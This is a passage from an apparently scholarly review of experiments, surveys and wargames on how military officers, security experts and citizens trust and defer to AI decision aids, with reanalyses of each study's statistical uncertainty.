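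The lack of a public sample is a problem for anyone hoping to use the much larger body of research on citizens, though not for an army that wants to predict how its own officers would choose. Researchers can partly make up for it by comparing junior officers with senior ones and by finding a public survey that varied the same features. Both are possible with the American war-college survey described below, but not with the largest military experiment on AI advice, which is Israeli.

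### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky recreated the interface and functions of an AI system that armed forces use to help choose targets. They then ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who assessed intelligence about a target and decided whether to approve a strike. The intelligence came from the AI system for some participants and from human intelligence officers for others. The University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, suggests that soldiers might defer to the AI because it seems objective and efficient, or might prefer human analysts because of the AI's limitations and because it is unclear who answers for its errors.

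In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that soldiers were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers rather than AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). This gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The team found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls this a single study with clear limitations.

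The extra detail was a form of "explainable AI", meaning features that show users the basis for a recommendation. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Schneier's blog, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the second added three pieces of source data to its scenarios. If so, soldiers were not randomly assigned to see the extra detail, and the gap may have closed either because of the source data or because the second group of soldiers differed from the first.

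A sample of 2,015 people still leaves some uncertainty. If each experiment had about 1,000 participants, half saw each source, and everyone judged one strike, the margin of error for the gap between the sources would be about six points either way. A gap that had "disappeared" could therefore still be several points wide. The margin for the change in the gap between experiments would be about nine points. Both margins would be narrower if each participant judged several strikes.

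It also matters how the gap closed. The figures below are invented.

| Information given | Approve, human source | Approve, AI source | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief report | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Detailed report, if detail reassures people about the AI | 60% | 60% | None |
| Detailed report, if detail exposes weak cases from either source | 50% | 50% | None |

Detail removes the preference for human analysts in both of the last two rows, but soldiers approve more strikes in one and fewer in the other. An army that added explanations to its software to protect civilians would want to know which effect to expect and whether the explanations helped soldiers reject bad recommendations. Testing the latter requires scenarios in which some recommendations are bad.

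How far the result generalizes depends on who took part. Israel conscripts many of its citizens, so "military personnel" there is a broader category than in a volunteer force, and most people in it will never approve an air strike. According to the same reader's summary, being male, holding conservative views and feeling vengeful towards the adversary were associated with higher approval of strikes. These traits could make soldiers and citizens differ greatly in their baseline approval without changing the effect of the AI label.

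Timing may also have mattered. The University of Haifa's description, written before the experiments, mentions press reports about Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza. Participants had probably heard criticism of those systems, much as the Dutch civil servants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's study had heard about a discriminatory algorithm beforehand.

### Whether fewer approvals amount to aversion

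Shandler and colleagues describe their result as algorithmic aversion, but it is weaker evidence for that than it first appears.

Consider what a careful soldier should do. Let p be the probability that the target is genuine, B the benefit of destroying a genuine target, M the cost of hitting a mistaken one, and H the harm to bystanders, which occurs either way. A strike is worthwhile if pB is greater than H + (1 − p)M, which means that

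p > (H + M)/(B + M).

Suppose B is 10, M is 5, and the soldier thinks human analysts identify targets correctly 85 per cent of the time and the AI 75 per cent.

| Harm to bystanders | Certainty needed | Target named by a human (85%) | Target named by the AI (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower (H = 4) | 60% | Approve | Approve |
| Higher (H = 7) | 80% | Approve | Refuse |

The soldier trusts the AI ten points less than the human in both rows, but this affects her decision only when many bystanders are at risk. A constant, modest distrust of machines would therefore produce the Israeli soldiers' pattern, in which the gap was widest at high collateral damage, even if high stakes did not make people more suspicious.

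Whether she is wrong to refuse depends on how accurate the AI is, and a scenario with no correct answer can't establish that. It can show only that soldiers treat the same information differently when its source changes. The finding of no automation bias has the same weakness because, as in the Dutch experiments, people who show no preference for the machine may still rely on it too much.

Another difficulty is that the AI in the Israeli scenarios recommended strikes, so soldiers who distrusted it held fire. In a warning centre, distrust can instead make war more likely, as when an AI aid classifies a launch as a harmless satellite and the officer does not believe it. Researchers could test this by having the AI advise against a strike. Soldiers averse to AI would then override its advice more readily than a human analyst's, and would approve more strikes as a result.

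Soldiers who are more cautious about each recommendation can still approve more strikes overall. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. If soldiers approved 90 per cent of the human-made list and only 45 per cent of the AI's, they would approve 90 strikes in the first case and more than 8,000 in the second. They would also have far less time to examine each target. Press reports cited in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* describe human checks in Gaza that lasted under a minute.

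### A shooting task with right and wrong answers

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe an experiment that did define a correct answer. The participants were 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy, most of them in their third year. Each trainee played a gunner who covers colleagues on a reconnaissance mission through a camera and a remotely controlled weapon. The trainees watched 12 filmed clips of about 20 seconds each. A stranger appeared in every clip, and the trainee either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

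The rules of engagement allowed trainees to shoot only if they had positively identified hostile intent. Shooting was therefore correct if the stranger posed a threat, for example by aiming a rifle at the gunner's colleagues, and wrong if he was carrying a camera or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had labels in the style of object-recognition software, which were correct in some clips and incorrect in others. Dobos and colleagues told the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong.

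Neither the presence nor the accuracy of the labels had a statistically significant effect on how often trainees decided correctly. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the trainees relied on what they saw themselves and gave the software little weight, partly because of the warning.

If so, they misjudged some clips by eye. In one of the two sets of clips, the stranger carried either a rifle or a camera. Taken at face value, the published coefficients for the clearer version of this footage imply that trainees were right about 93 per cent of the time when he had a rifle but only 29 per cent of the time when he had a camera, which means they wrongly shot him in roughly seven out of ten camera clips. They could have learned from a correct label that he was unarmed. Ignoring the software was harmless in the other set, where trainees who saw the clearer footage were right more than 90 per cent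 of the time whether the stranger held a gun or a phone.

However, the experiment was too small to establish that labels have no effect. For a clip of average difficulty in the rifle-and-camera set, the coefficients imply that trainees were right 67 per cent of the time with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with a correct one. If equal numbers of clips had correct labels, incorrect labels and none, the margin of error around this three-point gain runs from a loss of about 14 points to a gain of about 15. The analysis also averages the labels' effect over all the clips in a set, so an effect would have been harder to detect if labels helped a great deal with cameras but not at all with rifles.

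The Australian trainees hardly reacted to the AI, but the Israeli soldiers approved fewer strikes because of it. The reason may be that people consider the source of a claim mainly when they cannot examine the evidence. The trainees watched the scene themselves. The Israeli soldiers had to rely on someone else's account, and their preference for human analysts faded once they had more evidence. If this explanation is right, the source will matter least to an operator who can see the raw signals and most to a head of government who hears only a summary. Nobody has tested this by giving the same recommendation to people at both levels.

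### What senior American officers say they trust

Experiments seldom include people who are close to advising a president. In October 2023, Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. The American armed forces draw their generals and admirals from these colleges' students. Most of the officers surveyed were between 36 and 55 years old. In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) reports nearly 100 usable responses and says this convenience sample does not represent the US military.

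The survey was a conjoint experiment. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology and rated their trust in each one from 1 ("strong distrust") to 5 ("strong trust"). The descriptions varied nine features at random:

- the platform (ground, air or space)
- the purpose, such as strikes, protection or intelligence collection
- the precision
- how far the machine acts on its own
- the number of civilians killed
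- the number of soldiers saved
- the contribution to the mission
- the regulation (none, American or international)
- another country that uses the technology.

Each officer gave nine ratings, for a total of more than 800 observations, so Lushenko could estimate the effects of many features from a small group. He converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them over all descriptions that shared a feature. The table also shows his averages converted back to the original scale.

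| Feature of the technology | Average trust (0 to 1) | On the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum precision | 0.70 | 3.8 |
| Substantial precision | 0.62 | 3.5 |
| Moderate precision | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| Control shared between human and machine | 0.68 | 3.7 |
| Full autonomy | 0.59 | 3.4 |
| International regulation | 0.67 | 3.7 |
| American regulation | 0.66 | 3.6 |
| Highest number of civilian deaths | 0.47 | 2.9 |

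Precision had a clear but moderate effect on trust. Going from the lowest level of precision to the highest raised trust by 0.11, or a little under half a point on the five-point scale. Most of the increase came with the last step, from substantial to maximum precision. One officer wrote that a strike system with no human to hold accountable should be more than 95 per cent accurate.

Civilian deaths mattered much more. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the most civilians than when it killed at most two. Officers also trusted fully autonomous systems less, especially for strikes, and preferred technology that saved more soldiers or contributed more to the mission. Neither the platform nor which other country used the technology made a meaningful difference, even when that country was China or Russia.

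In *Trust but verify*, Lushenko concludes that service members question the merits of working with such machines. However, all but one of the averages in the table are above the midpoint of the scale, which suggests that the typical officer leaned slightly towards trust unless the technology killed a great many civilians.

The strongest results are unlikely to be due to chance. When Lushenko repeated one description at the beginning and end of the survey, officers' answers agreed 87 per cent of the time. Some smaller effects are less certain, because he compares more than 20 features with a baseline and counts results as significant at the 10 per cent level. About two comparisons would reach that level by chance even if none of the features mattered. Officers trusted AI slightly more for protecting troops than for strikes, but the difference of 0.05 is significant only at that level.

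### The battlefield and the war room

Lushenko presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, such as whether to go to war, but its scenario starts after leaders have decided to fight. Officers had to imagine "a large war involving the United States", in which army forces use a new technology against an equally strong enemy. Features such as the platform and the number of soldiers saved describe a weapon or a scouting drone, rather than a program a president would use to check whether a missile warning is real. In his 2024 account of the same survey, Lushenko writes throughout about trust on the battlefield.

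Lushenko defends the wider reading on the grounds that senior officers have to connect tactics with strategy, so they probably judge AI by similar standards at every level. He invites researchers who disagree to repeat the survey with scenarios about deterring or ending a war. Some of the standards probably carry over, since an inaccurate system is unwelcome at any level. Others, such as those concerning civilian deaths, have no obvious counterpart for a warning aid, which does not itself kill civilians. Any deaths that followed from its errors would depend on what leaders did next.

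Lushenko defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, but his officers gave their ratings after learning how many civilians the technology had killed and how much it had helped the mission. Their ratings therefore partly reflected the outcome. In a crisis, an officer has to decide whether to believe an assessment before anybody knows the result.

Most importantly for deference, nobody in the survey received any advice. An average of 0.70 therefore does not show that officers would follow a highly precise system 70 per cent of the time, or more often than one rated 0.59. At West Point, cadets and young civilians had almost the same trust scores but switched their answers at very different rates.

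The ratings are more useful for predicting what officers will support. War-college graduates help the armed forces decide which systems to buy, how to test them and how to train people to use them. If these graduates trust precise, supervised systems more, they may press for those. Operators in warning centres will then have to work with the chosen system, whatever their own opinion of it.

### Where officers and citizens seem to agree

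Lushenko took his levels of precision and autonomy from a line of research on public attitudes that includes a 2023 study he published with Sarah Kreps and two others. By his account, citizens and officers both prefer AI that is more accurate and leaves more control to humans. He also cites three studies in which both citizens and security analysts preferred non-lethal uses. In another survey, Americans' main objection to fully autonomous weapons was the risk that they would misidentify targets. On these features, the public surveys alone would have been enough to predict the direction of the officers' answers.

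Regulation is the exception. Kreps and her colleagues found that it did not affect public support for AI, while the officers' trust was about 0.09 higher under international regulation than under none. Officers seem to want rules of some kind, since Lushenko's averages for international and American regulation, 0.67 and 0.66, are statistically indistinguishable, although he stresses international oversight in particular.

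Two features of an officer's job could explain such a gap. Armed forces train their members in the laws of war, so the word "regulation" may mean more to them than to most citizens. Officers may also think about who will be blamed for accidents, and Lushenko suggests that outside approval could shield commanders. Lushenko cites Horowitz and Erik Lin-Greenberg (2022), among others, who observe that people in human-machine teams tend to blame the machine for mistakes.

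Another of Lushenko's results gives the second explanation only weak support. Officers who favoured congressional approval for military AI also trusted the technology more, by 0.14. But he did not vary congressional approval at random. He asked officers about it after they had rated the technologies, and the result is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Officers who like both Congress and new technology would produce the same pattern even if they never thought about blame.

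As in the invented example of the AI label, a significant effect in only one of the two surveys does not show that officers and citizens react differently. Lushenko's p-values imply that the standard error of the regulation effect was about 0.03. If a large public sample had rated the same technologies, the difference between the groups would have been significant only if regulation raised citizens' trust by less than about 0.03. But one survey measured citizens' support and the other measured officers' trust, so subtracting one result from the other would not show how the groups differ.

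The contrast is worth testing because the experiment would be cheap. Researchers could give Lushenko's nine descriptions, unchanged, to a thousand citizens. They could also tell half of each group that an inquiry will examine any civilian deaths. If concern about blame explains the officers' interest in regulation, citizens who expect an inquiry should start to care about regulation too.

### Rank, role and country

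Lushenko repeated the survey experiment with a more junior group in November 2023. Nearly 500 cadets in the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which prepares students across the United States to become officers, took part, producing more than 4,000 observations. The cadets trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, particularly if those systems contributed the most to the mission.

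The second result matters more because it concerns how people react to a change in the machine rather than how much they like machines in general. If experience teaches officers to care about accuracy, citizens with no military experience might care about it even less than these cadets. The West Point experiment gives this idea some support, since the young civilians in it hardly responded to whether an adviser had been extensively tested, while the cadets did. But one study measured changed answers and the other measured ratings, so their results can't be placed on a single scale from citizens to colonels.

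Age could also account for the difference between the cadets and the senior officers. The cadets grew up with digital technology, and Lushenko suspects that older officers may be more inclined to distrust AI. If generation is the cause, the generals of the 2040s will trust AI more than today's generals do, whereas if experience is the cause, the cadets will become warier as they rise through the ranks. Researchers could test this by surveying the same people again after ten years of service, or more quickly by comparing officers of the same age with very different amounts of command experience.

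An officer's role can matter as well as rank. In 2017, Jacquelyn Schneider and Julia Macdonald reported that American troops who direct air strikes in support of ground forces preferred aircraft with a pilot on board to drones when soldiers on the ground were under fire. Drone operators in the same armed forces disputed the findings. The operators worked with drones every day, while the troops directing strikes depended on them from a distance. Similarly, staff in a warning centre work directly with its systems, while participants in a president's conference rely on those systems from a distance.

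Evidence from outside the United States and Israel is thinner. In 2025, Miron and colleagues studied the attitudes of senior British officers at the Joint Services Command and Staff College, some of them on its most advanced courses. According to Lushenko, the considerations these officers used to judge AI were largely consistent with those in his own survey, whether the decision was tactical, operational or strategic. Britain and the United States are close allies whose officers train and fight together, so their agreement is weak evidence of how officers in Russia, China, India or Pakistan would judge an AI system during a nuclear crisis.

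## Crisis simulations with practitioners and think-tank experts

The American war-college officers rated each weapon alone, and their ratings had no consequences. In a crisis simulation, or wargame, players take roles such as deputy secretary of defense, decide how to respond to a briefing, and then face the other side's next move. Several research groups have included AI in such games and recruited people who work in security.

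### What a simulation adds and what it costs

Wargame players have more reason than survey respondents to consider retaliation before recommending a strike, because they have to deal with it in the next round, even though only the game is at stake. Andrew Reddie, who designs such games at the University of California, Berkeley, makes a similar argument in the World Economic Forum's *Researchers want you to play this game to understand the risks* (2019). He says people filling in a questionnaire have "no skin in the game", while players who can win or lose are more likely to show how they would respond.

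Many simulations also put players in teams, which resembles a president's meeting with advisers more closely than a survey does. Researchers can see whether one player's doubts about an AI system persuade the others.

The main drawback of these simulations is that they produce few observations. Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues write in *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* that wargames have often been one-offs that may not collect data rigorously. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), for example, describes a game at George Mason University in which one team of people and one generative AI system each handled a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. A single team's choices can suggest ideas, but another team might have done the opposite.

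Some researchers therefore run the same game many times and randomly vary one detail of the briefing, a method known as experimental wargaming. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* recommends it for studying AI in nuclear decisions.

Repeating a game helps less than the number of players suggests, because teammates influence one another. Suppose that n people play in teams of m, and that r measures how alike teammates' answers are, from 0 (no more alike than strangers' answers) to 1 (identical). The game then provides about as much information as the following number of people answering alone:

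n / [1 + (m − 1)r]

Two hundred experts in teams of five give an effective sample size of 200 if teammates' answers are uncorrelated, and about 111 if the correlation is 0.2. If each team gives a single answer, the sample size is 40.

### AI as an aide and AI in command

Christopher Whyte, who teaches homeland security at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, ran two large simulations with military and policy professionals for his article *Bolts from the blue*. According to the school, he compared a crisis without AI, one in which AI supported human decisions, and one in which AI was authorized to make decisions itself.

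When AI served as a tactical aid, the professionals behaved much as they would in a traditional crisis. When it was in charge of several aspects of the crisis, they hesitated, reported more uncertainty and asked for more intelligence. Whyte attributes this to compounding uncertainty about what the system can do, who is in command and who is morally responsible. He doubts that familiarity with AI alone would remove it.

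The result for the tactical aid is more relevant to a warning centre, where people decide with advice from software, but it is also harder to interpret. Professionals who ignore the aid will behave as they always have, but so may those who accept all its reports, if the reports resemble what they usually get from analysts. Researchers could distinguish the two groups by including some false reports in a simulation and recording who acted on them.

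Officials can ask for more intelligence without distrusting a machine too much. Suppose an official has an 80 per cent chance of making a good decision by acting at once, and waiting for more information would raise it to 90 per cent. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance of missing the moment to act is below about 11 per cent. That condition may hold in a dispute that lasts for weeks, but probably not when missiles could land within half an hour.

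Whyte (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the “Great Machine” Problem*, examines how homeland security and emergency management professionals react to AI during an attack. The VCU Wilder School says that almost 700 people from the United States, Germany, Britain and Slovenia took part, although the article's abstract describes them as decision-makers from across the United States. All participants faced a foreign government interfering in an election in their country. The attackers were human hackers in one version and hackers with AI assistance in another. In the third, participants learned that a "strategic" AI program was directing the whole operation.

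The professionals who faced the AI-directed attack were more hesitant, doubted their training and asked for more intelligence. The other two groups generally followed their training. Since the foreign government was behind the attack in every version, the professionals seem to have hesitated because an AI was directing it. Their training had prepared them for human opponents, and they may not have known how much of it still applied.

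A small group of participants who believed that AI could eventually replace their profession entirely reacted very differently. They took risks and acted against their training when they faced the AI-directed attack. Whyte did not assign this belief at random, so people who hold it may be bolder for other reasons. The group was also too small for precise comparisons. If one participant in ten held the belief, about 23 of them would have faced each version of the attack, and the margin of error for a difference between two versions would be about 29 percentage points.

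It is less clear whether expertise changed the reaction. The VCU Wilder School reports that experience and education influenced how people responded to AI-assisted hackers but not to the AI-directed attack. But according to the abstract, people's wariness when AI was shaping events depended on their level of training. If the school is right, a highly trained official might react to an AI opponent much as a novice does, which would be a reason to expect citizens to react similarly. The study had no public sample to test this.

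Whyte's two projects have similar designs and similar results, and their samples may overlap, so they should not count as two independent confirmations. The election study also concerns an enemy's AI, so its participants, like the British legislators who read about an automated Russian threat, did not have to decide whether to trust their own side's AI.

### A rival with unknown AI

*Algorithmic Stability* reports on two tabletop exercises run in early 2023 by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The 29 players each had at least ten years of national security experience. They advised Green State, a nuclear power whose ally was in a territorial dispute with another nuclear power, Purple State. CSIS invented the countries so that players would not rely on their opinions of China or Russia.

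Players were split at random between two rooms and received the same information except for one intelligence estimate. In one room, the estimate described Purple's AI capabilities. In the other, players knew that Purple had AI but not how it used it. Purple's moves followed a script that became more violent each round, whatever the players did:

- In round one, the dispute became a crisis, and each player chose three responses from 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options.
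- In round two, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases and killed four of Green's military advisers, and players chose a military response and a part of Purple's military network to attack.
- In round three, Purple hit Green's satellites, early-warning radars and bomber airfields with conventional weapons and threatened to use nuclear ones.

The estimate did not significantly change the mix of responses in round one, how forceful they were, which part of the network players attacked, or how likely players thought nuclear escalation was. The only significant difference came in round three, when players who knew about Purple's AI chose limited strikes and those who did not chose a stronger conventional attack. The players who did not know argued that hitting harder would end the conflict sooner and make up for what they did not know.

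This result is fragile for two reasons. First, CSIS reports six comparisons, and even if the estimate had no effect, six independent tests would have about a one in four chance of producing at least one significant result. Second, players discussed their options with others in the same room, so one persuasive person could have swayed the whole group. If each exercise had two rooms, and answers within a room were even slightly correlated (r = 0.2), the 29 players would provide about as much information as 13 people answering alone.

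The results that were not significant are just as uncertain. Even with 29 independent players, the margin of error for a difference between the groups would be about plus or minus 36 percentage points. In round one, players who knew little about Purple's AI chose options of middling force 60 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the other group. CSIS thinks the first group was probing its rival. A 24-point gap could matter a great deal in a real crisis, but this game had too few players to establish it.

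CSIS concludes that AI will "augment but not fundamentally change strategy". The game could not test this, because the rival, Purple, had AI in both groups, which differed only in what players knew about it. CSIS suggests adding a version where the rival has no AI, and comparing experts with the general public, partly because experts "tend to get things wrong".

Whyte's professionals became more cautious when AI directed the attack, while the CSIS players became more forceful when they did not understand their rival's AI. The stage of the conflict may explain the difference. Before fighting starts, an official who is unsure about an opponent can wait and gather information. By round three, the CSIS players believed they were at war and that waiting would do them more harm. Chivvis and Kavanagh cite an experiment by Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg in which people were more willing to retaliate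 when an enemy's AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed Americans than when a human operator did. Unfamiliar AI may therefore make people more cautious before anyone has died and more aggressive afterward.

### Experts who learn how accurate an AI weapon is

In the CSIS and election games the opponent had the AI, but in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues gave it to the players' own side. They recruited 214 people with academic, intelligence, military or government backgrounds and put them in 48 teams. Each team played senior officials advising the president during a confrontation between an American aircraft carrier group and Chinese vessels near Taiwan.

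The carrier group has a new AI system that links the defences of all its ships, tells friend from foe and chooses targets. It can fire by itself or wait for a person to approve each shot. According to the briefing, full autonomy makes it 25 to 30 per cent more effective. It has passed its tests, but nobody has used it in a crisis. The commander wants permission to switch it on, and only the president can give it.

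Each team learned that the system had assessed threats correctly either 70 to 85 or 95 to 99 per cent of the time, and that the crew had either basic or thorough training. Teams then recommended rules for using force, such as letting the AI choose targets and fire, letting it choose targets while a person fires, or leaving both decisions to people. The president's three priorities were to protect American lives, to limit damage to the ships and, last, to avoid escalation.

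Neither the system's accuracy nor the crew's training had a statistically significant effect on the teams' recommendations. This is surprising because accuracy should have mattered a great deal. The table is based on a hypothetical case in which 100 small vessels surround the carrier and five are about to attack. It uses the midpoint of each accuracy range and assumes the system is equally accurate for hostile and harmless vessels.

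| Accuracy | Hostile vessels it identifies | Harmless vessels it marks as hostile | Marked vessels that are really hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 77.5% | 3.9 of 5 | 21.4 of 95 | 15% |
| 97% | 4.9 of 5 | 2.9 of 95 | 63% |

If the less accurate system fired automatically, most of the people it killed would be harmless. A team that understood this should have been much less willing to let it fire automatically.

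The experts may not have noticed the difference, or they may have noticed it and wanted a person in control either way. A system that is right 97 per cent of the time still makes mistakes, and one mistake could start a war with China. The accuracy figure was a single sentence in a long briefing, so some teams may have paid little attention to it. Lushenko's war-college officers did put more trust in more precise systems, but they rated the systems one after another, which makes such differences easier to notice.

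The game could also have missed a real effect. Each team submitted one set of recommendations, so the comparison is between two groups of about 24 teams. If half the teams in each group chose a given option, the margin of error for the difference between groups would be about 28 percentage points either way, and the true difference would have to be about 40 points for the game to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. Treating the 214 players as independent observations would wrongly reduce the margin to 13 points.

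In the second half of the game, the president has switched the system on regardless of the team's advice, and it has killed Chinese fishermen by mistake. Some teams were then told that China wanted to exploit the incident to gain control around Taiwan, and others that it was calling for calm. China's attitude did affect their response. The contrast with accuracy suggests that the experts paid more attention to an opponent's intentions than to their own system's error rate, but the two attitudes may simply have differed more than the accuracy figures did.

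In the second half, participants were not asked whether to leave the system on. Their answers could have shown whether experts lose faith in a machine after seeing it fail, as ordinary people did in Dietvorst's experiments.

Recruiting 48 teams of experts is expensive, so it would be convenient if language models could play some of them. Lamparth and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, all now superseded. Describing every simulated player as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the models' choices. If even such extreme traits have no effect, models like these can't be used to study how expertise changes a decision.

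### SIGNAL and the effect of a security background

*Evidence of the unthinkable* (Reddie and Goldblum, 2023) comes closest to putting experts and the public in the same game, which did not involve AI. It analyses 425 games of SIGNAL, in which three players compete online for territory and resources. Two of them have nuclear weapons. In about half the games, these two have only high-yield weapons, and in the rest they also have "tailored" ones, such as low-yield bombs that destroy a smaller area.

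The 1,275 players came from a convenience sample, a university laboratory's pool of volunteers and Mechanical Turk. Reddie and Goldblum asked players whether they had worked in national security and whether they knew about nuclear issues, then checked whether those who answered yes played differently. They did not recruit a separate group of experts. The table shows their main estimates, converted into changes in the odds. In the first two rows, each figure is the effect of adding one more player who answered yes to the game.

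| Outcome | Worked in national security | Reported nuclear knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone uses a nuclear weapon | Odds 8% higher | Odds 7% lower |
| Anyone uses a high-yield nuclear weapon | Odds 40% higher | Odds 1% lower |
| A given player uses nuclear weapons first | Odds 6% higher | Odds 26% lower |

Reddie and Goldblum describe the differences in nuclear use as negligible. Only the 40 per cent increase is significant at the 5 per cent level, and the 26 per cent decrease is significant at the 10 per cent level. The 40 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it counts all players, including the one who had no nuclear weapons to use.

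The last row is the best comparison of individuals, since it covers only players who had nuclear weapons and records what each of them did. About 36 per cent of these players struck first in games without tailored weapons. Given the margin of error, the rate among otherwise similar players with a national security background could be between about 29 and 48 per cent. The two groups may have played alike, but this range does not rule out a difference large enough to matter.

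A further analysis of whether each of 850 nuclear-armed players ever used nuclear weapons is less precise than it looks. Its estimate of the tailored weapons' effect is identical to the estimate for whole games, and its log-likelihood, a measure of fit that adds up across observations, is exactly twice as large. This would happen if both nuclear-armed players in a game always had the same result, either because every first strike provoked a nuclear reply or because the analysis recorded the game's outcome for both. In either case, the 850 players provide only 425 independent results on this question.

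Results differed much more between the game and a survey than between players of different backgrounds. Reddie and Goldblum gave 208 people a questionnaire with similar scenarios. They estimated that tailored weapons raised the share who recommended a nuclear strike from about 33 to 64 per cent. In the game, players used nuclear weapons about 73 per cent of the time with or without tailored weapons.

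Survey respondents could recommend as many options as they liked without having to choose among them, which probably inflated the effect. When Reddie and Goldblum counted only people who ranked a nuclear strike as their first choice, the effect was no longer significant. A survey of either citizens or generals that finds a large effect from labelling advice as "AI" could exaggerate it in the same way.

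The 73 per cent figure is also a reason to be cautious about games. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so SIGNAL's players were clearly far more willing to use one than real leaders have been. They may have truly wanted to win, but they had no real fear of nuclear war.

SIGNAL's players with security experience were volunteers who had worked in the field, and few are likely to have advised a minister. Reddie (2024) still lists elite and non-elite play as a sampling issue for wargames, and games between people and machines as a possible extension. Comparing elite and non-elite players in such games would bring SIGNAL much closer to the question of AI advice.

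### Whether advisers catch a machine's error or spread it

A president hears from several people at once, and a group might notice a mistake that one person would miss. The experts in Chivvis and Kavanagh's exercise on a blockade of Taiwan gave reasons to expect this and reasons to doubt it. The exercise collected their opinions and did not measure how well they used AI, so it can help identify what might happen but cannot be used to estimate how often.

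On the positive side, the experts wanted to compare the AI's recommendations with those of the human participants. The AI became, in Chivvis and Kavanagh's words, "just another voice in the process". It could also improve the discussion by proposing options nobody had considered or arguing against the group's preferred plan, which might stop advisers from settling on the first idea they heard.

One expert compared having an AI in the meeting to having Henry Kissinger there. If advisers think a machine knows more than they do, an analyst who spots a mistake may keep quiet, especially when time is short. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the agency that builds the best system could gain influence over the others. The Department of Defense has the money to build it, so a group that defers to the AI may also be deferring to the department's view of the crisis.

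A calculation shows why both outcomes are possible. Suppose an adviser working alone objects to 40 per cent of wrong AI warnings and 10 per cent of correct ones. The table shows how often three such advisers would stop a warning under different rules.

| How the advisers decide | Wrong warnings stopped | Correct warnings stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser alone | 40% | 10% |
| Three judge independently, any objection stops it | 78% | 27% |
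| Three judge independently, two must object | 35% | 3% |
| Three follow whoever speaks first | 40% | 10% |

Three independent advisers catch almost twice as many errors as one if a single objection is enough to flag an error. If they decide by majority vote, they catch fewer than one adviser would, because most advisers miss most errors. If everyone follows the first speaker, they catch no more than that speaker would alone, though it looks as if three people have checked the warning.

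Stopping a warning on any objection also blocks more than a quarter of the correct warnings. If nine in ten warnings are correct, the vote makes fewer mistakes overall. But the stricter rule is better if acting on a wrong warning is more than about five times as bad as dismissing a correct one. Many people would say this is true of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

The American system follows none of these rules, because the president can order a launch over everyone's objections. Advisers can help only by changing the president's mind, and they may have little independent evidence. If all three have read the same AI-based summary, they will tend to miss the same errors, and their agreement will make the president more confident without making the warning more likely to be true.

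Deliberation is therefore more likely to catch a machine's error in a slow crisis, such as a blockade, than after a missile warning. During a blockade, diplomats, intelligence officers and commanders can consult different sources and return the next day with different answers, whereas in a ten-minute conference they can do little more than repeat what they have been told. Whyte's professionals wanted more information when AI was in charge, and the CSIS players tried to slow the crisis down through diplomacy, but both responses need time.

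Groups of citizens may be a poor guide to how groups of policy elites deliberate, even if individual citizens are a good guide to individual elites. Strangers in a laboratory have no rank, so a participant can freely voice doubts about the AI, whereas a colonel with the same doubts may have to contradict a general who has just endorsed it. If so, an experiment on citizens would overstate how well deliberation works as a safeguard among officers.

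None of these simulations compared teams with people working alone on the same AI advice. Reddie and Goldblum ask whether teams would play differently from individuals, and researchers could answer this for AI with a task that has right and wrong answers. Some teams would see the AI's assessment before any discussion, while members of the others would first write down their own judgements privately. The experiment would need about 100 teams of each kind, or 600 officers in teams of three, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20-point difference in how often teams accept a wrong warning. That is nearly three times as many people as Lamparth and colleagues recruited, but Whyte's election study had almost 700 participants, and Friedman recruited far more officials than that from classes at four military colleges.

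## Automated advice in cockpits, clinics and military operations

Most players in crisis simulations first encounter the AI in a briefing, but pilots and radiologists work with automated advice for years, and soldiers have relied on it in combat. Studies of these professionals can show whether training and experience protect people from a machine's mistakes, although few compare them with ordinary citizens.

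### Students and pilots in flight simulators

*Automation*, a report by Skitka to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and a set of gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

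Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to report, compared with 3 per cent for students without an aid. Those with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, even though the correct reading was on the same screen, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six.

The aid still improved the students' overall performance, from about 84 correct responses out of 100 to 89. Skitka's averages imply that they gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled correctly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If every event mattered equally, and students behaved the same way however often the aid failed, the aid would help overall as long as it failed less than about one time in five. A warning centre would need a far more reliable aid, because a single failure there could outweigh years of routine successes.

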